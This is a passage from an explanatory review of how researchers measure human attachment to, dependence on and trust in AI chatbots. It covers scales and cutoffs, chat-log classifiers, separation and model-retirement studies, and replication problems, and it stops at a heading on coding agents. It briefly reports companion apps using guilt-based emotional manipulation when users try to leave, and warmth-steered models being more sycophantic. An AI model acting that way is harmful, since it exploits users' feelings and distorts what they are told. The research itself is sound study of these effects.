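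Attachment is also a poor indicator of harm. Kasturiratna and Hartanto found that people who were more attached to AI were lonelier and more socially anxious, but also reported more positive emotions and greater life satisfaction. A survey at one point in time can't show whether AI relieved their loneliness or deepened it.

Asking people whether they feel dependent on AI doesn't reliably measure attachment either. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 chatbot users aged 18 to 25, of whom 74 agreed that they felt dependent on AI. On existing scales, those 74 did not score as dependent. The scales may have missed them, but the participants also used the word differently, describing dependence as constant use, a wish for efficiency and handing over tasks. When asked whether they used chatbots to manage their feelings, the 74 gave a median answer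 of 2 out of 5. Most were probably talking about convenience and lost skills rather than emotional need.

Both sides could probably accept a questionnaire that asks directly about harm. It could ask whether people have lost sleep, missed work or stopped seeing friends because of a chatbot, and whether they have tried to cut down and failed. A clinic could follow up on those answers without deciding whether the problem is an addiction. If a company measured only hours of use or warm feelings, most of the people it identified would be satisfied customers.

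### Whether any scale has a justified cutoff

No scale of attachment to AI or dependence on it appears to have a justified cutoff. The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale has no clinical cutoff, and researchers treat its scores as a continuum. For the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, even the range of possible scores is uncertain. Vasiliu describes 11 questions scored from 1 to 4, with totals from 11 to 55, but the highest total those questions could give is 44.

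Neither the midpoint of a scale nor the top 10% of scorers is a good cutoff. On the HAABI, people who called their AI a tool or assistant had a mean of 2.23 and a standard deviation of 0.98. If their scores roughly follow a bell curve, a cutoff at the midpoint, 3 out of 5, would flag about a fifth of them. A top-10% cutoff would always flag one person in ten, whether or not anyone was being harmed.

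To justify a cutoff, researchers would have to compare scores with an independent judgement of harm. For example, clinicians could interview several hundred users without seeing their questionnaires and decide which were suffering because they depended on an AI. The researchers would then choose a score that separated the two groups reasonably well, and test it on new people. Wei and colleagues suggest that their five-item scale can support screening. Their sample of 5,855 people is large enough to show that the questions form a single factor and work similarly for both sexes and across school stages, but these findings don't establish which score should cause concern.

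Even a tested cutoff score can produce mostly false alarms. If emotional dependence harms 3 in every 100 users, a cutoff that identifies 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would flag about 12 in every 100 users, of whom only 2 or 3 were being harmed. That many false alarms may be acceptable if the company sends flagged users a friendly message about where to find support, but not if it restricts their accounts.

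### Matching the scale to the question

Cheng and Yu's scale seems the best starting point for studying attachment as psychologists define it, because it covers support, separation and the secure base. Researchers would need to add questions about seeking closeness and whether the AI is replaceable. The HAABI is a good alternative for studying people in romantic or close relationships with a chatbot, especially if researchers report its four parts separately. The EHARS is useful for studying how people relate to an AI once other evidence suggests they are attached to it.

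The LLM-D12 makes more sense for general-purpose chatbots, where a company may want to know whether a new feature increases reliance for decisions, companionship or both. Adding its two halves together would hide which kind of reliance had increased. A very large survey might have room only for Wei and colleagues' five questions, which could show whether average emotional dependence differs between two designs. To find out whether a difference matters, the survey should also include questions about harm and about whom people turn to besides the chatbot.

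## Observing attachment through use, separation and loss

Attachment questionnaires ask people how they would feel without an AI, which people can easily misjudge. While a chatbot is available, someone who likes it and someone who is attached to it may both open it every evening and recommend it to friends. If they lose access and are offered a similar chatbot, only the attached person should keep missing the original. Separation is therefore the strongest test of attachment, but it is hard to arrange, and companies mostly look at use, which they already record.

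### Time spent with a chatbot

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested what time spent with a chatbot can show in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI. They randomly assigned 981 people to nine ways of using ChatGPT, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's choice). Participants had to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day and could choose to use it for longer. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

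The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. People who used the chatbot more, whatever their condition, had consistently worse outcomes, but this doesn't show that the extra use did any harm, because they chose how long to use it. A lonely month could lead someone both to talk to a chatbot for longer and to score worse at the end. To test whether longer use causes worse outcomes, researchers would have to assign people different amounts of use, such as ten or forty minutes a day.

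Time spent could still be a useful warning sign even if it doesn't cause dependence, but it has too many other causes to work well alone. In this trial people averaged only a little over five minutes a day, so most of the recorded time reflected the instructions. In ordinary use, someone may spend a long session on a practical task such as a tax return. The app can also lengthen sessions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave, such as appeals to guilt about neglecting the companion. These tactics increased engagement even among people from the general population, who had no reason to be attached to the chatbot.

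### Finding emotional reliance in chat logs

The content of conversations should be more informative than their length. Staff can't read millions of chats, so companies use classifiers, which are usually language models instructed to decide whether a conversation fits a written definition. The definition might cover users who express affection for the chatbot or say they prefer it to their friends.

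For OpenAI's *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran such classifiers on more than three million conversations. They found that emotional content was rare and came disproportionately from a small group of heavy users. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) put emotional conversations of all kinds at 2.9% of the total, and companionship and roleplay together at under 0.5%. These percentages can't be used to rank the two products, because they count different things (users, messages and conversations) and rely on different definitions.

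To check a classifier, researchers have people label a sample of the same texts. The labellers first have to agree with each other. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, wanted to find posts about losing or leaving an AI companion among 307,717 Reddit posts. Two of them independently labelled 500 posts and agreed on 97.2%. That sounds nearly perfect, but only about 10% of the posts were relevant, so two people who marked a tenth of the posts at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

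kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Their kappa was 0.82, which is still high. They then used a language model to find candidate posts, because searches for words like "deleted" and "goodbye" had missed posts about a changed personality or an odd update.

Next, researchers compare the classifier's labels with the human ones. Precision is the share of flagged texts that fit the definition, and recall is the share of fitting texts that the classifier flags. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one unattached user in a thousand, those users would make up about 0.10 percentage points of its 0.15% estimate, and the true figure could be a third of that estimate. Low recall would lower the estimate.

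OpenAI also asked clinicians to rate whether ChatGPT's replies were appropriate, and they agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. They did not rate whether the user was dependent on ChatGPT. Even if labellers agreed about dependence, they could still be wrong. From the log alone, they might mistake a novelist drafting a love scene for an attached user, or miss the attachment of a widower who asks for recipes every night because the house is quiet. A classifier also can't detect whether someone has stopped calling their sister. The missing check is to compare flagged and unflagged users on something outside the chat, such as an interview or their reaction to an outage.

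### A trial that ended with a goodbye

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 3,534 UK adults with a built-in separation. Of these adults, 2,028 signed up to talk to an AI for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and the other 1,506 had a single conversation and a follow-up survey about a month later.

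The AI was Llama-3.1-70B, a language model whose internal workings researchers can alter. Kirk and colleagues found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user, through humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the person. They added or subtracted this direction in different amounts to make five versions, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (intensely warm). This gave finer control than written instructions, and users couldn't easily change the model's assigned manner through conversation. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or UK policy, with an AI that either remembered earlier conversations or did not.

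In separate tests, models steered towards relationship-seeking were also far more sycophantic, meaning they told users what they wanted to hear. Some of the effects may therefore come from flattery rather than warmth.

Nearly all the outcomes were ratings from 0 to 100. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones over the four weeks.

| Outcome | What the researchers recorded | Type | Difference |
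|---|---|---|---|
| Separation distress | Feeling sad that the week's conversations were over | Rating | +6.0 points |
| Reliance | Wishing to discuss problems between sessions; having used the AI's information or advice | Rating | +2.7 points |
| Self-disclosure | Feeling comfortable sharing personal thoughts | Rating | +2.5 points |
| Perceived understanding | Feeling connected to the AI and understood by it | Rating | +10.3 points |
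| Future companionship | Stated likelihood of seeking it from an AI | Rating | +5.8 points |
| Saying goodbye | Whether people spent unpaid time on a farewell | Observed choice | Not significant |

Even "self-disclosure" was a rating of comfort rather than a count of the secrets people told. "Reliance" included people's unchecked reports of having acted on advice.

Participants spent roughly the same amount of time with the AI, but their separation distress differed by six points depending on the AI's manner. Measuring only minutes of use would have missed almost all of this difference.

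In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. About half of that change came from people growing tired of the warm versions, and the other half from people growing to like the cold ones. Over the same month, separation distress rose by about 1.9 points a week in all groups, and slightly faster with warmer versions (p = 0.045). Perceived understanding, which Kirk and colleagues also count as a marker of attachment, fell. It is therefore more accurate to say that separation distress rose than that attachment as a whole did.

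Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when the question meant something different. On the first three Fridays people were facing a weekend without the AI, and on the fourth they were losing it for good. They were also losing a paid study that 93% of them said they had enjoyed. Every group received the same pay, so losing the pay can't explain why warmer versions produced more distress, but it could explain part of the rise over time.

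The same problem weakens the trial's most striking figure. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of people as showing signs of dependency because their separation distress rose while their liking fell. The main analysis counted any rise and any fall, however small, and each person rated their separation distress at most four times. The comparison between groups is more useful. About one more person fitted this pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

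The researchers observed only one choice, at the end of the study. They told people that the servers would shut down, and that they could say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. After the month, 44% chose to do it, and they reported much more separation distress than those who didn't (65.6 against 35.9), so the choice is related to the feeling. But relationship-seeking versions did not produce significantly more goodbyes overall. The rate was highest for the moderately warm version, but it was also raised for the coldest one, where 15.8% of those who said goodbye felt worse about the AI afterwards.

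Politeness or curiosity could explain many of the farewells. The odds of a goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one conversation, which implies that roughly 28% of people said goodbye to an AI they had met once. Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the longer or shorter study, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A better test would be to offer people an equally good new AI for free and observe whether they pay a small sum to keep their own.

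### When a company changes or removes a chatbot

Real losses affect people who chose their chatbot and have used it for months or years. In February 2023 an Italian regulator acted against Replika, a companion app, partly because minors could reach sexual content. The company removed erotic roleplay worldwide, and chatbots that had flirted the day before now asked to change the subject. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the change. The daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points and stayed high for nearly a month. Over the same weeks of the previous year, it fell by one point.

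This is good evidence that the change upset people, but less clear evidence of grief. The researchers used a classifier to sort posts by emotion. After the change, sadness was the most common negative emotion, at 43 posts a day. Anger, fear and surprise were each at about 30, but sadness was not significantly more common than any of them.

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users, then restored it for paying users within days, after protests. According to De Freitas's 2026 review, both this change and the earlier change to Replika caused a backlash, but Replika users expressed more sadness, used more language that suggested poor mental health, and more often described the total loss of their companion's persona. In both groups, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health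 and to long for its return.

We would expect this pattern if companion apps create stronger attachment than general assistants, but the two losses also differed in kind. Replika users kept the app, but it now rejected them sexually. The company didn't restore the feature until late March, and then only for people who had joined before February. ChatGPT users lost a model and quickly got it back. Comparing people within each group who did and didn't see the chatbot as a partner provides stronger evidence, because they had been through the same event.

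De Freitas and colleagues also tried to separate mourning from disappointment directly. They asked 120 Replika users to imagine permanently losing their Replika, a pet and five other things, including their favourite app and brand. Two items measured disappointment ("I would be disappointed" and "I would feel frustrated"), and two measured mourning (whether they would mourn the loss, and whether life would have less meaning).

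| Imagined loss | Disappointment (0–100) | Mourning (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Pet | 81 | 75 |
| Replika | 75 | 64 |
| Favourite brand | 64 | 47 |

People expected to be as disappointed by losing their favourite app (75) as by losing their Replika, but they expected to mourn their Replika significantly more. A single question about being "upset" would probably have missed this difference. How often people used each thing was also strongly related to how much they expected to mourn it, so frequency of use is some evidence of attachment.

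But these are predictions about an imagined loss, and the researchers recruited respondents through Replika's official channels with the help of its chief executive. Almost half of the respondents regarded their Replika as a partner. The survey shows that devoted users distinguish mourning from disappointment, but it doesn't measure how many users are devoted.

### Who posts, and whether it is grief

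Public posts have the same weakness, but to a greater degree. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied the #Keep4o campaign against the removal of GPT-4o, using 1,482 English posts on X from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed a relationship with the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. But the posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of nearly four each, so these are not percentages of people. A few users who posted often could have written many of the 402 posts about relationships.

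People also had to use a campaign hashtag to be in the sample, so it missed users who quietly switched to another product and users who were too embarrassed to admit what they had lost. Omitting the first group would make attachment look more common than it is among all users, and omitting the second would make it look rarer. Lai's sample also excluded Japanese posts, among which *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) reports a high share of attachment. No count of posts can therefore show how many of ChatGPT's users were attached to GPT-4o.

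Researchers interpret the campaign differently. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which tested users' claims that later models were colder, interprets it as grief driven by attachment rather than a rational judgement about lost capability. Lai gives more weight to complaint. Some posters had built their work around GPT-4o and lost access to it without notice, and Lai argues that removing users' choice of model turned private grievances into a protest about rights. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) also suggests a mixture. Of roughly 57,400 posts that its researchers could classify, 14.9% were mainly about users' experiences with GPT-4o and about 15.3% were about the company's conduct.

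In Lai's sample, 93 of the 192 posts that described practical dependence also expressed a relationship. Someone who writes "I want my friend back, and I want a refund" is both grieving and complaining. Lai also notes that public posts are partly a performance. A campaigner may have learned that grief gets more attention than a request for a longer notice period.

What people say they have lost is better evidence of attachment than how upset they sound. Someone who is grieving describes the loss of a particular partner, rather than complaining about a feature, a price or a broken promise. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of Replika users after the app changed. Users who felt that their companion's identity had changed reported more mourning and worse mental health. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners,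 one user mourned a companion that was "nothing like themselves on GPT-5", although other users had managed to transfer theirs to the new model.

Posts written soon after a change to an AI companion can also be misleading. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who thought a change was reversible got stuck in repeated attempts to fix their companion. In the first week, such a person may post mostly technical questions, which a grief classifier would miss.

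The most convincing evidence would come from following the same people through a loss. A company that plans to retire a model could invite a random sample of its users to answer a few questions about mourning, disappointment and sleep a month before the retirement, a week after it and three months after it. The company could also offer some of them an alternative with the same memory and manner, to see whether that ends their distress. Random sampling would include people who never post, and the earlier answers would show who was already struggling.

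### Classifying one user's bond

De Freitas argues that people's ties to AI companions are attachment relationships because users show all four classic signs of attachment. But the evidence for each sign comes from different people, and nobody has shown all four in one person with one chatbot. Interviews with 14 Replika users show closeness, Reddit posts show separation distress, and experiments on loneliness show comfort. De Freitas concedes that the evidence for the fourth sign, the secure base, is the most tentative.

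Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, published a procedure in September 2026 that requires exactly that. It asks four questions about one person and one artificial partner:

1. Is there a tie at all? The person must keep seeking contact by choice beyond the first few weeks, say that the relationship matters, and show distress at a real interruption.
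2. Is the tie selective? Given a matched alternative, the person must choose this partner, and the researcher must record the choice as behaviour.
3. What does the partner regulate? Its presence must measurably change the person's body or emotional state, for example by speeding recovery from stress.
4. Does it provide security? The person must seek it out under threat, or explore more confidently when it is available.

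An attachment requires a yes to questions 1, 2 and 4. A yes to questions 1, 2 and 3 indicates an "affective social bond", in which a particular partner helps to regulate a person's emotions and body without necessarily making that person feel secure. Weaker results have other names. Khan and Blagrove also insist on separating "not met" from "not tested", since a study that never tested for security can't show that it was absent.

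Suppose Nadia has talked to a chatbot she calls Sol every evening for seven months, and agrees to take part in a study.

| Question | What the researcher does | Result | Classification so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tie | Checks her logs, leaving out work use, and sends her short surveys during a two-day outage | Nightly contact; she is distressed and says Sol matters to her | Affectional tie |
| 2. Selectivity | Offers Sol and an identical chatbot without their shared history for two weeks | She spends 90% of her time with Sol | Affiliative preference |
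| 3. Regulation | Measures her heart rate and skin conductance after mock job interviews, with Sol, with the other chatbot and alone | She recovers faster with either chatbot than alone | Affiliative preference, because the calming isn't specific to Sol |
| 4. Security | Gives her very hard puzzles with Sol, the other chatbot or neither available | She persists longer, and turns to a chatbot after failing, only when it is Sol | Attachment |

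If the researcher had stopped after the second question, they should have reported that Nadia showed an affiliative preference and that security was untested, rather than that she was unattached. The researcher would need to run each test over several sessions and vary the order, because one bad puzzle could change the result.

The second question is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a robot. Khan and Blagrove suggest copying a robot's history to an identical robot, and expect a person with a selective tie to still prefer the original. Owners of Sony's robot dog AIBO, for instance, paid to have their own units repaired instead of buying newer models. Sol has no body, so a copy with the same model, settings and seven months of history would be Sol in every way Nadia could detect. The researcher has to decide what counts as the partner, and could vary the parts separately by offering Nadia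 a new model with her history and the old model without it. Nadia may also prefer Sol only because she doesn't want to explain her life again, so the researcher should give the alternative a factual summary of her life.

Khan and Blagrove applied the procedure to published studies and found none that established an attachment or an affective social bond. They classed De Freitas and colleagues' work on lost companions as evidence of an affectional tie, because it recorded distress at a real loss but offered no matched alternative. They gave the same label to a study of families who had kept a robot for four years, even though the procedure's first question requires distress at an interruption and nothing had interrupted the families' access. A researcher who adopts the procedure should decide in advance how much evidence each answer needs.

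Separation tests that work better can also cause more distress. Taking Sol away distresses Nadia most if she is attached to it, and she agreed to the study before anyone knew whether she was. Khan and Blagrove recommend asking for consent again before any separation, and advise against causing separations at all for children, care-home residents and other vulnerable people. For those groups, researchers can prepare surveys in advance and send them out when the next outage happens.

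## Judging whether a result will replicate and hold outside the laboratory

Many of the results described so far come from a single study of one AI, often with a few dozen participants. Before acting on such a result, readers need to know whether it would recur with new participants and whether it would hold for people who use a real AI for their own purposes. They can judge much of this from the published paper, starting with the number of participants.

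### Sample size

Power is the chance that a study will find a statistically significant result if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Detecting a correlation of r with 80% power takes about 8 ÷ r² people. The table gives more exact figures and shows what happens in studies with only 24 people.

| True correlation | People needed for 80% power | Chance of a significant result with 24 people | Average correlation among those significant results |
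|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 | About 30% | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 194 | About 15% | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 783 | About 7% | 0.48 |

With 24 people, only correlations above about 0.40 reach significance, so a study that small can't produce a significant correlation of 0.2, even if that is the true value. If 100 teams each tested 24 people for a true correlation of 0.2, about 15 would get a significant result, and their correlations would average about 0.49. If journals published only those 15, readers would see consistent results more than twice as large as the real effect. The correlation of −0.49 in Stites and colleagues' repeated ERP experiment with 24 participants is about the size we would expect of a significant result even if the true correlation were weak.

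Noisy measures make the problem worse. If noise reduces a correlation from 0.5 to 0.3, a study needs 85 people instead of 29.

As a rule of thumb, a comparison between two groups needs 16 ÷ d² people in each group, where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. A medium-sized difference of 0.5 therefore requires 64 people per group.

A good paper explains how the researchers chose their sample size. If it doesn't, readers can look at the confidence interval instead. A correlation of 0.43 in 24 people has a 95% interval from about 0.03 to 0.71, which is some evidence that two things are related but almost no evidence about how strongly.

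### Linking brain differences to behaviour

Findings from studies that compare people's brains are even harder to replicate. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) used three collections of brain scans from about 50,000 people. It correlated features such as the thickness of the brain's outer layer with measures such as cognitive ability and psychiatric symptoms. The largest correlation between a single brain feature and a single measure that held up in new participants was only 0.16.

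The typical brain imaging study has about 25 participants. Marek and colleagues found that in samples of that size, chance could move a correlation by as much as 0.52 in either direction (the 99% interval), so two teams could reach opposite conclusions about the same association. In samples of fewer than 500, only about 5% of associations replicated in a second sample of equal size.

Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, objected that models combining many brain features need fewer people. In one high-quality dataset, their preferred model gave replicable results for five of the six characteristics they tried, with 75 to 500 participants. One of the six was age, and the others were tests of thinking and memory. In *Reply to* (Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues, 2023), Marek's group ran the same method on a larger and more varied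 dataset. Of 64 associations, 31% replicated with 1,000 participants, 14% with 500 and none with 75. A few hundred people can evidently be enough for a strong association, but researchers don't know in advance whether theirs is strong.

Better design can also reduce the number of participants needed. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, found that about 200 people were enough to detect the link between age and grey matter reliably when most were near the middle of the age range, and fewer than 100 when most were near either end. Scanning each person a second time also helped a lot. A trust researcher could copy the first method by recruiting people with very high and very low trust. But the correlation would be larger than among ordinary users, and the researcher should report this.

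Both sides of the dispute agree that studies comparing a person with themselves don't need thousands of people. Spisak and colleagues point to a model for detecting a passing state that was trained on only 20 people and worked well in more than 600 others. The study of 90 men's grey matter and their trust in AI compared different people with each other, and that design does need thousands. ERP researchers need far fewer people to test whether a person's brain responds differently to an algorithm's mistakes and its correct answers, but they lose that advantage when they test whether more trusting people respond more strongly.

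Trust in a particular system may also be harder to link reliably to brain scans than a stable trait is. *On the replicability of diffusion weighted MRI-based brain-behavior models* reports that links between brain wiring and stable traits replicated in 16 of 32 cases, compared with 5 of 26 for more changeable states. A user's trust in a chatbot can change within hours, so a brain scan from the previous week is unlikely to reveal much about it.

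### Flexible analysis

A large sample doesn't protect against researchers trying many analyses and reporting the one that worked. Suppose a team records gaze, sweating, heart rate, pupil size and EEG while people use an AI. It looks at three time windows after each answer, and scores trust both as a number and as high or low. That gives 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 ways to test whether a signal predicts trust. If no signal does, the team should still expect an average of 1.5 significant results at the usual cutoff of 0.05. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Tests on the same people give correlated results, so the real chance is lower, but still far above 5%.

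The team can have this problem without running all 30 tests. It might look at a graph, notice a bump in the second window and test only that window. The researchers may honestly believe they ran one test, although they would have tested the third window if the bump had been there.

One remedy is to correct for the number of tests, which only works if researchers count them all. Biswas and Lin (2026) did this carefully in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, a study of how chatbot users respond to different kinds of answer. They planned 54 comparisons across types of task and two collections of conversations. Their strictest correction covered 48 of these, including 14 they later found they could not estimate, and five results remained statistically significant.

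Two of those five contradict each other. When a chatbot displayed its reasoning, users in one collection leaned towards disputing the answer, while users in the other leaned towards asking for evidence. The collections differ in their users, their mix of chatbots and how they record reasoning, so both results could be right. But a team with only one collection would probably have published its result as a general fact about chatbot users.

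Preregistration helps readers spot choices that researchers made after seeing the data. Before collecting data, researchers publish a dated plan with their hypothesis, sample size, measures, rules for excluding participants and main analysis. Readers can then compare the plan with the paper. If the plan is only "we will test whether gaze predicts trust", most of the choices are still open, so the label "preregistered" isn't enough by itself.

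Preregistration also makes a negative result more informative. The smell of hexanal, which resembles cut grass, can increase people's trust in one another. In *No Evidence for an Effect of the Smell of Hexanal on Trust*, Croijmans, van Erp and colleagues tested whether it also increases trust in a robot. Their experiment was preregistered and included a placebo smell, and neither participants nor experimenters knew which smell was present. They found no evidence that hexanal increased trust in the robot. Without a preregistered plan, they could have searched for a subgroup or questionnaire item for which the smell seemed to work.

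Researchers can still explore their data if they label the results as exploratory. Humanoid Guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* describes a 2026 experiment that measured trust in a robot through choices, questionnaires, brain activity and a hormone in saliva. The main result was that the robot's errors reduced trust and reliance whether or not it used social gestures. A more striking but exploratory result was that people seemed to process an expressive robot's mistakes like offences by another person. Searching through four kinds of measure makes it easier to find a pattern by chance, so this result is best treated as a hypothesis for the next study.

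For statistical models, the equivalent safeguard is a set of data that nobody looks at until the model is finished. Spisak and colleagues recommend testing a single final model on it once. The usual alternative, cross-validation, repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest, but researchers can keep adjusting the model until the tests look good. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues describe a competition to find signs of a condition in brain scans, in which cross-validation results kept improving the longer teams spent with the data. The models with the best cross-validation results did worse on data the organisers had held back. Researchers who report 80% accuracy at detecting trust should therefore state how many models they tried and whether anyone had looked at the test data beforehand.

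It is unclear how common these safeguards are in research on people and AI. In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) reports that, among hundreds of experimental papers, hardly any were preregistered and fewer than 10% had openly available data. This is one practitioner's impression rather than a systematic count, but readers can easily check any paper for preregistration and open data.

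### When a repeated experiment gives a different result

A direct replication repeats an experiment as closely as possible with new people. A clear example concerns Computers Are Social Actors, the theory that people automatically apply social rules to computers. In the original 1994 experiment, a computer taught students some facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. The students then rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. People are usually kinder about someone's work to their face, and the students likewise gave the computer 5.6 when they answered on the same machine and 4.5 on the other.

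Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, used the original scripts with 132 people instead of 20. Both groups rated the computer 5.7. The 95% interval for the difference is about −0.37 to 0.31 standard deviations, which is consistent with a small politeness effect but not with one close to the original difference of about 1.6.

Heyselaar concludes that the effect was real but has worn off. In the early 1990s, people had rarely used a computer that behaved socially, but now such computers are familiar, so the theory may apply only to new technology. If that's right, some of today's findings about chatbots will also stop holding. Novelty can also fade quickly for an individual user. Heyselaar describes a study in which people talked to a chatbot for three weeks and rated it less likeable and the relationship less intimate with each conversation.

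But the original result could have been wrong or greatly exaggerated. With ten people per group, only a difference of more than about 0.94 standard deviations could reach significance. The published statistics, as Heyselaar gives them, are also slightly inconsistent. A t-value of 3.5 with 17 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.003, not below 0.001 as stated. The result is still significant, but readers can find this kind of error in a minute with an online calculator.

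Heyselaar suggests that people now assume all computers share data through the cloud, so participants may have been polite on both machines. Another possible explanation is that the participants were Dutch students rather than students at Stanford. Davis-Stober et al. (2025), in *How can we make sound replication decisions*, report an argument that even a healthy field should expect some replications to fail, partly because methods and populations change.

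The novelty explanation is plausible but too easy to fit to past results. Heyselaar counts robots as new in a 2016 study that found social behaviour towards them, and as familiar in a 2021 study that didn't. Heyselaar also counts a text chatbot from 2003 as familiar. Unless someone measures how new the technology was to the participants, novelty could explain almost any pattern of successes and failures.

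To tell whether a finding was false from the start or has stopped being true, researchers could repeat the politeness experiment today with both a desktop computer and a technology that participants have barely used, and ask about their experience with each. If the effect has faded as people gained experience, it should appear with the new technology and be strongest in the least experienced people. If it appears with neither, the 1994 result was probably a fluke. For current research on chatbots, the simplest precaution is to repeat the same experiment every year or two, so that researchers can detect a decline while it is happening.

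Direct replications of experiments on trust in AI, or on taking its advice, seem to be rare. Teams often build their own AI and interface, and Collins found that papers seldom give enough detail for others to rebuild them. Vereschak and colleagues warn that designs and measures vary so much between studies of trust in AI that replicability can suffer. Nobody yet knows how large the problem is in human-robot research, according to IEEE RO-MAN's *Towards Conducting Non-Trivial, Multi-Site Replication Studies of Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2024). Studies of commercial chatbots are also hard to repeat because the company may have changed or retired the model. If the researchers saved every answer the chatbot gave, a later team can at least show the same answers to new people.

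### Participants, tasks and simulated AI

A result can replicate perfectly in one laboratory after another and still not hold in a hospital. In the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople or online crowd workers. Nearly half used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven had no working AI at all, only advice that the researchers had prepared. The average experiment had 309 participants, so sample size was often adequate. (The standard deviation was 274, which suggests that a few very large studies raised the average.)

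Prepared advice lets researchers fix how often the AI is wrong and show everyone the same mistakes, which they need for a fair comparison. But they also choose what the mistakes look like, and made-up mistakes may be easier to spot than those a real system makes.

The stakes are often imaginary too. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) searched for studies of AI advice in risky situations and analysed six. In several, the risk existed only in the wording of the task. Only one deliberately exposed people to AI errors, and their stated trust fell more than their reliance did. Little research has directly tested how people react to AI errors under risk, and six studies are too few to show how they usually react.

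Experiments are also short. People in a typical reliance experiment see an AI's advice a few dozen times at most, while Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

A difference between two designs is more likely to carry over to a new setting than a rate measured under one design. If crowd workers accept 40% of an AI's wrong answers about used cars, we can infer almost nothing from that rate about radiologists, because it depends on how hard the task was, how obvious the errors were and how often they occurred. But if people who answer before seeing the advice catch more errors than people who see it straight away, difficulty and stakes don't explain the difference, because they were the same for both groups. Someone should still test the difference on a small number of radiologists before a hospital redesigns its software.

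### What people do in real chatbot conversations

Records of real use avoid many of these problems, because people bring their own questions and have their own reasons to care about the answers. Biswas and Lin analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each with the user's next message, from conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to release. A language model labelled each next message "checking" if the user asked for evidence or confirmation, "challenging" if they disputed the answer, and "accepting" if they carried on without doing either. Of the 368,644 messages that responded to something checkable, 28.7% were labelled checking or challenging.

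Conversations varied widely around that average. Among those with at least five such exchanges, the most sceptical tenth had rates of about 71% or more. Long conversations about technical help were more than twice as likely to be in that tenth as long ones about writing.

Users did not necessarily trust the other 71.3% of answers. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much ibuprofen to take, reads the leaflet in the packet, finds that the chatbot was right and asks about something else. The log records that she accepted the answer, although she checked it more thoroughly than someone who typed "Are you sure?". The logs don't include clicks on sources or visits to other websites. If users had checked a fifth of the answers they seemed to accept, the true rate of checking or challenging would be 43% instead of 28.7%.

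Conversations that ended with the chatbot's answer are missing too, because there was no next message to classify. Some of those users were satisfied, and others may have given up on the chatbot. The people and chats in the data may also be unusual, because few people publish their chats, and those who do may pick entertaining ones, such as arguments.

The model's labels can also be wrong, as can those of classifiers of emotional conversations. One person reviewed 200 messages the model had labeled "checking" and 200 it had labeled "challenging", and agreed with 89% and 92% of the labels, respectively. Nobody measured how many cases the model missed, or whether a second reviewer would have agreed with the first.

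The logs also don't record whether the chatbot was right, so we can't tell from Biswas and Lin's 28.7% whether users trusted it too much or too little. Researchers could find out more by having experts check the accuracy of a random sample of answers, and by asking a random sample of users shortly afterwards whether they had checked the answer elsewhere.

### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

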